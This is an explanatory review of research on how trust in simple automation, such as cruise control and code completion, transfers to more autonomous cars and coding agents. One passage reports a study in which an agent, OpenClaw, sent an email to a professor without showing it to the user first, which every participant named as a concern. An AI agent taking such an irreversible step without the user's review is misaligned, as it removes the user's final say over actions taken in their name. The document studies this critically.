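# How trust in simple assistive tools carries over to more autonomous systems

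## Trust, reliance and degrees of autonomy

People often start using a highly automated system after years with a simpler one, and they judge the new system partly by the old. This is called trust transfer, a change in trust in one system or task that comes from experience with another. The concern is that people who are used to a dependable aid may expect the same dependability from a system that does far more on its own and fails in different ways.

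A driver may have used adaptive cruise control for five years, steering and watching the road while it holds a set speed and keeps a distance to the car ahead. If she then buys a car with a Level 3 feature, it will drive itself under set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and let her look away until it issues a takeover request, the signal that she must resume control. She has learned from cruise control that the car brakes in good time for slower traffic, and roughly how hard, but not how a car steers through roadworks or how quickly she can make sense of a road she has not looked at for ten minutes. Her cruise control's good record is also partly due to her watching the road the whole time.

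A programmer can make a similar move from code completion, which suggests the next piece of code for him to accept or reject, to a coding agent, an AI system that plans and carries out a whole programming task, editing files and running commands. After years of using code completion, he knows that its short suggestions are usually right and that a wrong one wastes a few seconds, but he doesn't know whether the agent will alter a file he never thought of or run a command that deletes data.

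### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, provides the standard vocabulary. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Reliance is the behaviour of letting a system act, or accepting its output, without checking.

Other writers had defined trust as a willingness to depend on someone, or as the act of depending itself. Lee and See object that this confuses trust with the other things that shape behaviour. They use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this model, so other factors can affect whether people act on it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching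 it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also matter. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley also listed trust, workload and risk among the influences on whether people use automation. They thought that use was hard to predict because these influences interact so much and people differ so much.

So a person can rely on something she distrusts, most obviously when checking costs too much. Suppose a programmer thinks that an agent's change has a one-in-ten chance of containing a bug, and that such a bug would take five hours to repair. Skipping the review then costs him half an hour on average. If the review takes an hour, he saves time by skipping it, even though one in ten is a poor opinion of the agent. Write *p* for the chance of an error as he sees it, *L* for the loss if the error gets through, and *c* for the cost of a check that would catch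 it. Someone who only wants to save time checks when

$$pL > c.$$

The same calculation can also lead him to review the work of a tool that he trusts quite a lot. If there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of a bug that would lose him 200 hours, the expected loss is two hours. Few people do this arithmetic explicitly, but it shows that trust affects the decision only through *p*. A driver who looks away from the road, or a programmer who approves a change without reading it, is relying on the system, but a study that records only behaviour cannot show whether that reliance came from trust.

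### Calibration, resolution and specificity

People can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automatic navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also mention paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Three properties describe how well a person's trust fits a system. The figures in the examples below are invented.

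Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's reliability. If a driver expects her car to manage 99 out of 100 motorway merges and it manages 90, she overtrusts it, because her trust exceeds its capability. If she expects it to manage only 70, she distrusts it, in Lee and See's sense that her trust falls short of its capability.

Resolution is how finely trust separates better systems from worse ones. For example, a programmer might try three coding tools that complete 99, 90 and 60 tasks in 100, but expect them to complete 85, 83 and 81. The tools' capability varies by 39 points, while his trust varies by only 4. His average estimate of 83 is correct, but he overtrusts the worst tool by 21 points and underrates the best by 14.

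Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. Lee and See distinguish two kinds. Functional specificity concerns the parts of a system. An agent might rename variables correctly 98 times in 100 but restructure a database correctly only 70 times in 100. A user who assumes a success rate of 84 in 100 for everything the agent does will be 14 points too trusting when it works on a database. Temporal specificity concerns moments. A car might keep its lane on 99 stretches of road in 100 when it is dry and on 80 in 100 in heavy rain, which falls a tenth of the time. A driver whose trust stays at 97 is right on average but 17 points too trusting when it rains.

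When several aids share one car or program, a person whose trust has low functional specificity treats them as one unit with a single level of trust, which is called system-wide trust. A person with component-specific trust has a separate level of trust for each aid. The difference matters for transfer because a driver with system-wide trust who comes to trust her cruise control will also trust the rest of the car more.

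### Who acts, who checks, and when

The usual names for degrees of driving automation come from an engineering standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts features by the roles of the person and the machine. Coding tools can be sorted the same way. Chat falls between completion and agents, since a programmer asks for code in ordinary language and decides what to do with the answer. Agents have at least two settings. In one, the agent shows a permission prompt, a request that the user approve one action before the agent takes it. In another, called auto-approve, the agent acts without asking about each step.

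| System | Who acts | Who checks | When the person must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (adaptive cruise control) | Car controls speed or steering; driver does the rest | Driver | All the time |
| Level 2 | Car controls speed and steering | Driver | All the time |
| Level 3 | Car does all the driving, under set conditions | Car monitors its own limits; driver stays ready | On a takeover request or an evident fault in the vehicle |
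| Level 4 | Car does all the driving under set conditions, and brings itself to a safe state if it must | Car | Never, while the feature is on |
| Level 5 | As Level 4, wherever a human could drive | Car | Never, while the feature is on |
| Code completion | Tool suggests; programmer inserts | Programmer | Before the code enters the file |
| Chat | Assistant writes; programmer copies, edits and runs | Programmer | Before using the answer |
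| Agent with permission prompts | Agent edits files and runs commands | Programmer, action by action | Before each action that needs approval |
| Agent on auto-approve | Agent edits files and runs commands | Programmer, if anyone | Usually after the work is done |

In the driving half of the table, the car visibly does more at Level 2 than at Level 1, but the driver's duty to supervise does not shrink. That duty changes completely at Level 3, even though the ride on a clear motorway may feel much the same as at Level 2. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the levels, gives a rule for the lower ones: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." Looking away is therefore a mistake at Level 2 but acceptable at Level 3, where the mistake would be to fall asleep and miss the takeover request.

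SAE International defines these roles by what the design expects of each party, so a driver who ignores the road under adaptive cruise control "still has the role of driver, even while s/he is neglecting it". The levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car may offer features at several levels. This can cause mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which automated mode is active or what it requires of the user. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the SAE scheme, and found a gap between the clarity it offers and what these groups understand.

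For coding tools, the last column matters most. A completion has no effect until the programmer accepts it, whereas under auto-approve the AI's changes take effect before anyone checks them, if anyone does. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish consultation, where a user asks for ideas or snippets and keeps the decision, from delegation, where the AI's output stands without revision. Chat is mostly consultation, but accepting an inline suggestion already counts as delegation by their definition. A programmer who moves from completion to agents has therefore been delegating for years, one line at a time, in conditions where doing so was nearly always harmless.

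SAE International discourages the word "autonomous", partly because people use it for anything from Level 1 upwards. To compare cars with coding tools, it is enough to use the word loosely and call a system more autonomous the more it does between human checks.

The driver in the example is still unusual. BMW has left its Level 3 system off the facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand, according to *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026). Other makers are moving towards such systems. General Motors plans to introduce eyes-off driving on a 2028 Cadillac, according to *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026). Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in Hefei, China, and aims to begin deliveries in 2027, according to *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026).

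### What counts as trust transfer

Trust transfer is a causal notion. A driver's trust in her new car is transferred from cruise control if she would trust the car less, or more, had she never used cruise control. High trust on the first day is not enough to show transfer, because it can have other causes.

General optimism about technology may explain why some people trust both simple tools and more autonomous systems. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish dispositional trust, which is a person's general willingness to trust, from the trust she learns by dealing with a particular machine. Someone who loves gadgets may trust a Level 3 car whether or not she has used cruise control for five years. The two kinds of trust are hard to tell apart outside an experiment. Lee and See cite a finding that pilots, who are used to automation,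 trusted and relied on it more than students did. Perhaps flying with autopilots had raised the pilots' trust, or perhaps people at ease with machines become pilots. Deciding between these explanations requires comparing people who differ in their experience but in little else.

Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system after a long run of good performance by that same system. Transfer, by contrast, is a change of attitude that comes from experience with a different system. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Timing helps to separate complacency from transfer. On her first drive, the owner of a Level 3 car has no record with it to be complacent about, so any effect of her experience with cruise control should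 show then. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) uses the term "initial trust" for trust before any experience with the system. After some months of driving, transfer and complacency will be mixed together.

Trust in a maker is harder to separate from trust that transfers between systems. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) treat an AI assistant and its developer as separate objects of trust. They also distinguish trust in competence from trust that the assistant or its developer has the right motives and commitments towards the user. A driver may trust a new car because of its brand, having never driven another car of that brand, and this is not transfer. But if using a good cruise control raised her opinion of the company, her trust has transferred from one system to the other through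 the maker. Giving people a second system from a different maker would show how much of the effect depends on trust in the maker.

### The argument for concern

The case for worrying about trust transfer has four premises.

1. A good record with a simple aid raises expectations of a more autonomous system.
2. Higher expectations make people check less or delegate more.
3. The autonomous system fails in ways the record does not cover.
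4. People do not correct their expectations before a costly failure.

The harm occurs only if all four conditions hold, and any one of them can fail while the other three hold. If each held in 80 percent of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in about 41 percent.

A good record with a simple tool may fail to raise expectations of a more autonomous one (premise 1). Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs about accuracy carry over between tasks within one AI system, but it may matter whether the new task is easier or harder. In the experiment by Soh and colleagues, people who saw a robot or a simulated car succeed at a hard task then trusted it with easier ones, but seeing it succeed at an easy task did not lead people to trust it with harder ones. Going from cruise control to a self-driving feature is a step from easy to hard. Gabriel and colleagues add that people who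 know an older version of an assistant may underestimate what a newer one can do. They also cite evidence that more autonomous systems seem more competent to begin with. If so, a user could overtrust an agent even without having used code completion.

Higher expectations may not change behaviour (premise 2). A better opinion of the system lowers *p* in the inequality above, but this changes the decision only if *pL* drops below *c*. A programmer who already skips reviews because they take too long will keep skipping them. One whose employer requires a review of every change will keep reviewing, though perhaps with less care.

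The third premise is about machines, not their users. Suppose a Level 3 car detects every situation it cannot handle and always issues its takeover request with time to spare. A driver who expects this because her cruise control never failed has reasoned badly, but her trust is well calibrated.

As for correction (premise 4), a review that Gabriel and colleagues cite found that trust in virtual agents and in AI embedded in other software tends to start high and fall with use. People do learn, then, but whether they learn in time depends on the order in which failures occur. For example, a user might need to see five harmless failures before he lowers his expectations. If failures are independent and each has a 5 percent chance of being costly, he will see five harmless ones before the first costly one about 77 percent of the time. If the chance is 50 percent, this will happen about 3 percent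 of the time.

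## How experience with one task shapes trust in the next

Trust transfer is easiest to see within a single system. When someone asks the same assistant to correct her grammar and then to plan a trip, the maker, name and screen stay the same, so they can't explain a change in her expectations. Biswas and colleagues designed their experiment around this kind of task switch.

### Three tasks with one assistant

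The researchers recruited 240 American adults online and gave each of them three tasks with what looked like a single AI assistant: judging whether a sentence was grammatical, planning a one-day itinerary, and answering questions about pictures. Each task ran for ten rounds. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right in 30 percent of the grammar rounds, 60 percent of the travel rounds and 90 percent of the picture rounds. They varied the order so that each task came first, second and third equally often.

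Before a task, participants estimated, from 0 to 100, the chance that the assistant would get the next item right. In each round they either answered themselves or let the assistant answer for them, with a bonus of up to £3 for good performance. They then saw the correct answer next to the assistant's and gave a new estimate. The experiment therefore recorded a belief and a decision for every round. The decision measured reliance in the strict sense, because participants who let the assistant answer gave up the chance to check its answer first.

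People whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. If one user finishes a task thinking the assistant is right 90 percent of the time and another thinks 60 percent, their estimates will start 9 to 12 points apart on the next task, although neither has seen the assistant attempt it.

A gap of that size changes behaviour only a little. People delegated more when they expected the assistant to be right. By the researchers' main estimate, going from certainty that it will be wrong to certainty that it will be right multiplies the odds of handing over an item by about six. But a gap of 9 to 12 points covers only a small part of that range. Someone who would otherwise delegate 50 rounds in 100 would delegate 54 or 55. When the analysis included both beliefs, confidence in one's own ability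 predicted less delegation, and the relationship was almost as strong.

Experience doesn't close the gap quickly. Bayes' rule gives how far a belief should move after new evidence, depending on how firmly the person held it before. Biswas and colleagues measured that firmness by asking participants what they would believe after one more right answer and after one more wrong one. Participants' beliefs then moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule prescribes. Suppose a user begins the grammar task expecting the assistant to be right 80 percent of the time, and holds that expectation as firmly as if she had already watched ten rounds. After ten real rounds with three right answers, Bayes' rule puts her expectation at 55 percent. If she moves half as far, she still expects 67 or 68 percent accuracy from an assistant that is right 30 percent of the time.

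### How much of the carry-over is personality?

Dispositional trust, a person's general willingness to trust, could produce some of this carry-over by itself. In this experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with starting beliefs that were about 8 points higher. Because beliefs change slowly, someone who starts every task optimistic will also end it optimistic, even if experience with one task has no effect on trust in the next.

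The main analysis gives each participant a personal baseline, but it assumes that this baseline is unrelated to the participant's belief at the end of the previous task. For an optimist, the two are related. A stricter analysis in the appendix compares participants only with themselves, and the effect almost disappears. When participants ended a task 10 points above their usual level, they began the next one 0.4 points higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

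Trust may still have carried over, because the stricter analysis has only two observations per person and its estimate is biased downwards. Someone whose trust happens to be unusually high at the start of the second task will also tend to finish that task with high trust. The analysis then pairs this high finish with a drop in starting trust from the second task to the third, which pulls the estimate towards zero or below.

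The order of the tasks offers a better test, since chance decided whether people came to a task from the 90 percent accurate assistant or the 30 percent one. Optimists should be about equally common in both groups, so personality can't explain a difference between them. Each extra point of accuracy in the previous task raised the next starting belief by 0.088 points, so people who came from the more accurate assistant started about 5 points higher. If those 60 points of accuracy had moved people's final beliefs in the previous task by 30 points, for example, the true carry-over would be a little under 2 points in 10, about half the headline figure.

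The remaining weakness is that accuracy never varied within a task. Everyone who had used the 90 percent assistant had used it on the picture questions, and may have been impressed that a computer can read pictures at all. *Mind the Gap!* (2025), by the same three researchers, describes an older experiment that avoids this problem. Some participants saw an AI that made the best possible prediction in both of two tasks, while others saw one with a systematic error in one of them. The error also lowered trust in the AI for the other task, and people delegated less to it. Trust therefore does carry over between tasks and affect behaviour, though I would put the effect well below 3 to 4 points in 10.

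### When carrying a belief over is reasonable

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust as irrational, on the grounds that a rational user would reset her beliefs when moving to an unrelated task. That holds only if accuracy on one task doesn't predict accuracy on the next, and usually it does to some extent. An assistant that is good at grammar probably runs on a stronger model than one that is bad at it, and stronger models tend to be better at planning trips.

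Suppose the user has a rough idea of how AI assistants vary. Write *A* for an assistant's accuracy on the first task and *B* for its accuracy on the second. If she learns that *A* equals *a*, her best estimate of *B* (strictly, the best that a straight line can give) is

$$E[B \mid A=a] = \text{mean}(B) + r\,\frac{\text{sd}(B)}{\text{sd}(A)}\,\bigl(a - \text{mean}(A)\bigr),$$

where sd is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely assistants differ on a task, and *r* is the correlation between the two accuracies across assistants. If *r* is zero, she should reset to the average for the second task, as the researchers say. If *r* is 0.7, and assistants average 70 percent on both tasks and vary equally on both, then an assistant that scores 90 on the first task should lead her to expect 84 on the second, and one that scores 60 should lead her to expect 63. A gap of 30 points becomes a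 gap of 21. With *r* at 0.3 it becomes a gap of 9, which is roughly what the participants showed.

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models, give some idea of the real *r*. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an analysis by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models on twelve tests, which found a mean correlation of 0.73. By that standard, the participants carried over too little trust from one task to the next.

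There are reasons, though, for a lower estimate of how well performance on one task predicts performance on another. In *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which pushes the correlations up. This year's assistants differ less from one another, so the correlations among them may be weaker. Some pairs of abilities are also barely correlated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), every correlation among six benchmarks is positive, but the one between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge is only 0.04 (some of these comparisons rest on as few as five models). *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) reports an intermediate pattern, in which most subjects follow a general trend but a smaller group departs from it so far that a single score would mislead.

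A user who doesn't know which kind of task pair she faces can justify almost any carry-over from 0 to 7 points in 10, so the participants' 3 to 4 points are not evidence of irrationality. Carry-over does harm when people use much the same *r* for every pair of tasks, because they then expect too much when ability at one task poorly predicts ability at the other.

People do distinguish somewhat between kinds of task. After Soh and colleagues showed participants a household robot at work, their trust in it on a new task of the same kind differed by 0.28 points, on a seven-point scale, from their trust in it on the demonstrated task. For a task of a different kind, the difference was 1.78 points. One of the statistical models the researchers fitted to such ratings, a Gaussian process, in effect extends the formula above to many tasks and replaces *r* with a learned measure of similarity.

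It is harder to say whether people assume too high an *r* for AI. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimate after each set how well a human or AI teammate had done. People expected the AI's abilities to correlate much more strongly across topics than a person's, even when they saw its actual scores. After a weak AI did poorly in the first round, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including the two in which they had underestimated it.

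The true correlations were about the same for human and AI teammates, so participants who expected the AI's abilities to rise and fall together were wrong in this study. They might have been right about an ordinary model. Kelly and colleagues had matched the AI to the human teammates by choosing a language model for each topic, which gave it a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

### What people infer from one answer

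Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of people generalizing from one question to another, to find out which tasks people think of as related. Participants estimated the chance that an AI model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. The researchers were measuring what they call the human generalization function, which takes one question and the model's answer to it and returns a person's belief that the model will get another question right.

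For most pairs of questions drawn at random, the belief didn't change. Two random questions from 79 tasks seldom seem closely related, and few people will revise their view of a model's arithmetic because it knew a fact about a television comedy. Overall, a statistical model of the survey responses estimated a 46 percent chance that people would revise their belief after a wrong answer and a 32 percent chance after a right one. People infer little about how a model will do on hard questions when it gets an easy one right, but they doubt it on hard questions too when it gets an easy one wrong. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two other studies in which people judged an AI more harshly for errors on easy tasks than for errors on hard ones.

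This need not contradict the carry-over between grammar and travel planning, because a single answer is very little evidence. If a user's belief stands at 70 and is as firm as if she had watched ten rounds, one more right answer should raise it by less than 3 points for the same task. If three-tenths of that carries over, her belief about another task rises by less than 1 point, which hardly anyone would report. Ten rounds in a row should have a larger effect. The 18,972 examples are also not a random sample. Because unchanged beliefs were so common, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and showed participants more of those.

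Their most surprising claim is that a better model can give worse results in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. A user who tries the first model on a few problems sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. When she sees the second model do multivariable calculus, she trusts it with all three kinds of problem. If she has equally many of each, it gets a third of them wrong.

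Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible whenever one model is at least as good as another on every question, the better model gets at least one question wrong, and the weaker model gets at least one right. In the proof, people send the better model a question it fails and the weaker model a question it can answer. The proof does not establish how often reversals happen.

One study scored eight models, now outdated, by how well people's predicted beliefs matched each model's answers, and gave more weight to misplaced trust as the stakes rose. When users needed to be more than 50 percent confident that a model was right before relying on it, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When they needed 99 percent confidence, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392.

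That reversal is weaker than it sounds. At the 99 percent setting, the score is almost the same as one minus the average chance people would have given the model of correctly answering the questions it got wrong. That chance was about 62 percent for GPT-4 and 61 percent for Alpaca. Failing fewer questions also hardly improves GPT-4's score. And BERT predicted these beliefs from the survey, so nobody in this test had chosen tasks for GPT-4.

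Later work supports the mechanism more than the ranking. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge how hard a task is for an AI by how hard it would be for a person. These judgments are wrong when a model struggles with different things than people do. *Large Language Models* (2024) mentions a model that could reliably compute (9/5)x + 32, the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula, but not (7/5)x + 31. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes models that can define a concept such as metaphor but then fail to recognize examples of it.

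Some evidence also comes from people doing their own work. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which management consultants could do worse with GPT-4 than without it when a task was beyond its abilities, even though the task resembled others it did well. Newer models fail less often and at different things, but users can still go wrong in the same way if the tasks a model fails at look just like those it does well.

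### Expecting accuracy and allowing action

In all of these experiments with language models, the AI only gave answers. An agent also acts, and people may think it competent without wanting it to act unasked. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science undergraduates five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. It can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated OpenClaw from 1 to 5 on seven questions. The average ratings for three of them appear here.

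| Task, in the order given | Success | Trust | Wish to approve actions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it first, and all 20 students named this as a concern, though several praised the message itself. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text, because he might have wanted to add or remove something. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without her authorization.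 A milder form appeared when the agent saved a schedule as a file without mentioning it, which surprised 8 of the 20.

The wish for approval was lowest on the file task, even though submitting the wrong file could lose a student a grade, so high stakes alone didn't produce this reaction. The agent only picked out the file, and the student could look at it before submitting anything. With the email, the agent took the irreversible step itself, and another person would see the result.

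Pochampally and colleagues suggest that expectations of competence may carry over between tasks while the wish for control depends on the task at hand. That could reconcile the ratings above, in which trust fell sharply for one task and recovered on the next, with the carry-over that Biswas and colleagues found. In the previous section's inequality, *pL* > *c*, experience with one task can change *p*, the expected chance of an error, for the next, but *L*, the loss if an error gets through, depends on the task. Suppose a good record halves *p* from 10 to 5 percent, and a check takes one minute. If an error would waste 15 minutes, the expected loss falls from 1.5 minutes to 0.75, and the user stops checking. If an error in an email would mean ten hours of embarrassment and repair, the expected loss falls from 60 minutes to 30, and she keeps checking.

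However, the inequality leaves out the user's desire for control. The student who might have wanted to change his email cared about having the final say on a message that would go out under his name. He was not worried that the agent would make an error, so even a perfect record would give him no reason to give that up.

The study is too small and too simple to confirm the split. Its 20 participants came from one university, and each rating came from a single question that the researchers wrote themselves. One student could have taken "trust" to mean confidence in the agent's ability, while another took it to mean comfort with its behaviour. The email task also had the lowest rating for success, so part of the fall in trust may reflect a poorer result. Everyone did the tasks in the same order. The agent sent emails without a preview, and one that showed a draft first might have had quite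 different ratings.

The fixed order also makes the recovery after the email hard to interpret. Average trust fell from 3.90 to 3.10 and then rose to 3.95, which suggests that the bad experience did not carry over to the next task. But the study had no group that skipped the email, so trust in the internship advice might have been higher without it. The students also never estimated the agent's accuracy before a task, so the study can't show whether that expectation carried over. An experimenter could test the split directly by varying the agent's record on one task, then measuring how accurate people expect it to be on the next and which actions they let it take without asking.

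*Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) provides some independent support for treating a robot's capability and intentions separately. People's decisions to hand a new task to a robot depended on their estimates of both, as well as on their overall trust in it. A good record on an earlier task is evidence mainly about capability.

If people do separate how well they expect a system to perform from what they permit it to do, this protects them only where the system lets them grant permission separately for different actions, a design discussed in a later section. A programmer who thinks highly of his coding agent can still insist on approving every command that deletes files, unless he has set the agent to auto-approve. The driver of a Level 3 car doesn't have that option. When she switches the feature on, she hands over every lane change and braking decision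 at once, so she has to decide on all of them together, based on how well she expects the car to drive.

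## How trust and distrust spread between separate systems

A driver who moves from cruise control to a Level 3 car switches to a different machine as well as a different task. The two systems may come from different makers and share no parts, so the past performance of one may be a poor guide to the other. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people keep their trust in one machine separate from their trust in another, usually by giving someone several automated aids at once and making one fail.

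System-wide and component-specific trust are the two ends of a scale. Suppose one aid has been right in a share $x_i$ of cases, and the average for all the aids is $\bar{x}$. A simple model of a person's trust in that aid is

$$T_i = (1-w)\,x_i + w\,\bar{x},$$

where *w* is the weight she gives to the group. Her trust is component-specific if *w* is 0 and system-wide if *w* is 1. If one aid is right every time, another is right 70 percent of the time, and *w* is 0.4, she will trust the first as if it were right 94 percent of the time and the second as if it were right 76 percent of the time.

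### One bad gauge among good ones

Keller and Rice introduced the two terms in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). Their participants flew a simulated drone while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an automated aid, whose advice they could follow or ignore. The aids were 100, 85 or 75 percent reliable, depending on the condition. An unreliable aid lowered people's trust in the reliable one beside it. In Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2009), 36 people watched two such gauges while tracking a moving target. They concluded that people used their experience of both aids to form a single impression of the whole system's reliability.

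With only two gauges, the bad aid made up half the system, and the flying left people little attention for telling the aids apart. Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges, gave only one of them a faulty aid, and dropped the flying. The faulty aid still affected how people treated the three perfect ones. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, also used four gauges, with aids that were either 70 or 100 percent reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern.

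*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) increased the number of gauges to eight. The aid for the first gauge was 70 percent reliable, and the other seven aids were perfect. For some participants the faulty aid gave false alarms, and for others it missed real faults. Both kinds of error made people depend less on the seven perfect aids, but false alarms had a larger effect. This was true both when there was an alarm and when there was none.

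Because the experimenters decided which aid would fail, these studies give good evidence that one aid's errors can cause distrust of another. People who distrust a perfect aid also respond more slowly and waste effort checking it.

### Failures that people only imagine

Later experiments used imagined scenarios instead of a simulator. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, asked 94 Americans to imagine a long flight. In one version the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and in the other nothing went wrong. Participants rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat-back screens on a scale from −3 to +3. In a second study, 120 Americans imagined a rental car. In one version, its low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. They rated their trust in the light, the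 cruise control, the reversing camera, the power steering and the antilock brakes.

People who read about a failure gave lower ratings in both studies. The failure accounted for 37 percent of the variation in ratings for the flight and 33 percent for the car, after setting aside variation due to other factors. But these figures exaggerate how much distrust spread to other devices, because they include ratings of the device that failed.

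Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, gave the oxygen-mask story to 392 people in the United States and India. In a comparison that left out the masks, the failure accounted for 18 percent of the variation, which corresponds to a fall in trust of about 0.9 standard deviations. Participants who read about the failure also gave lower trust ratings to the crew, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive.

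Some of this distrust is sensible, because masks that drop by mistake suggest poor maintenance, and the same mechanics may look after the flaps. Emotion also seems to matter. Among the Indian participants, about half of the fall in trust in the other devices was associated with how bad the story made them feel. But Mehta and Rice measured feelings and trust in the same survey, so low trust may also have caused some of the bad feeling. Rice and colleagues found that age, gender and income did not predict who would lose trust in the devices that still worked. The only predictor was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail, which is close to what the study was trying to predict.

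### Whether a good aid raises trust in a bad one

All of these studies examine how far a bad aid lowers trust in good ones. The worry about cruise control is that a good system will raise trust in a worse or untested one. The model above treats both effects the same way, and it predicts that the increase in trust will be larger than the decrease when most of the aids are good. With seven perfect aids and one at 70 percent, the average is about 96 percent. If *w* is 0.4, trust in each perfect aid falls by 1.5 points, while trust in the faulty one rises by 10.5.

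To detect that rise, an experimenter would have to compare trust in a faulty aid when the other aids are good with trust in the same aid when the others are equally faulty. The eight-gauge experiment compared a set containing one faulty aid with a set containing none, so it could show only how the faulty aid affected trust in the good ones. Participants couldn't trust those good aids too much, because they were perfect.

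Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, made the missing comparison. In her main experiment, 329 people watched two video feeds from robots searching an office building, and looked for terrorists, unconscious civilians and bombs. Each feed came with advice from an aid that was right either 75 or 95 percent of the time, except in a control group. In an earlier test with a single feed, people working without an aid had been right about 82 percent of the time, so the weaker aid was less accurate than unaided people. Some participants had two weak aids, some had two strong ones, and some had one of each. After 60 trials, they rated their trust in each aid from 1 to 9.

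| Measure | Beside an equal aid | Beside a better or worse aid | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the 75% aid | 5.59 | 6.03 | +0.24 |
| Trust in the 95% aid | 7.07 | 6.84 | −0.15 |
| Agreement with the 75% aid | 77% | 77% | about 0 |
| Agreement with the 95% aid | 85% | 83% | −0.28 |

People trusted the weak aid somewhat more when it was paired with a better one, but they did not agree with it any more often. They agreed with the strong aid slightly less often when it was paired with the weak one. Each difference has a margin of error of about ±0.28, so the table does not establish that the effect is stronger in either direction. The rise in trust is statistically significant at the usual threshold only because Ross had predicted its direction and used a one-sided test.

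Agreement is also an imprecise measure of reliance. Someone who was right 82 percent of the time and ignored an aid that was right 75 percent of the time would still agree with it on at least 60 percent of trials, if her errors were unrelated to the aid's.

Working with a better aid raised trust in a weak one mostly among participants who thought the aids were people. Ross told some participants that their two aids were students who had done the task before, some that they were robots of the same kind, and some that they were different kinds of robot. A better partner raised trust in a weak "student" by 0.59 standard deviations. It raised trust in a weak robot by 0.23 when the robots were different kinds, and by almost nothing when they were the same kind. A weak robot lowered trust in its better partner by 0.53 when they were different kinds and by 0.37 when they were the same. These figures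 are rough because each group had only about 33 people, but they suggest that pairing a weak robot with a better one lowers trust in the better one more than it raises trust in the weak one.

There is little evidence that trust in a simple machine spreads to a separate, more autonomous one. Ross's dissertation is unusual in measuring this effect, and it found little of it for robots. The two aids in her study also did the same job side by side for ten minutes, which is very different from a driver using one system for five years and then buying another.

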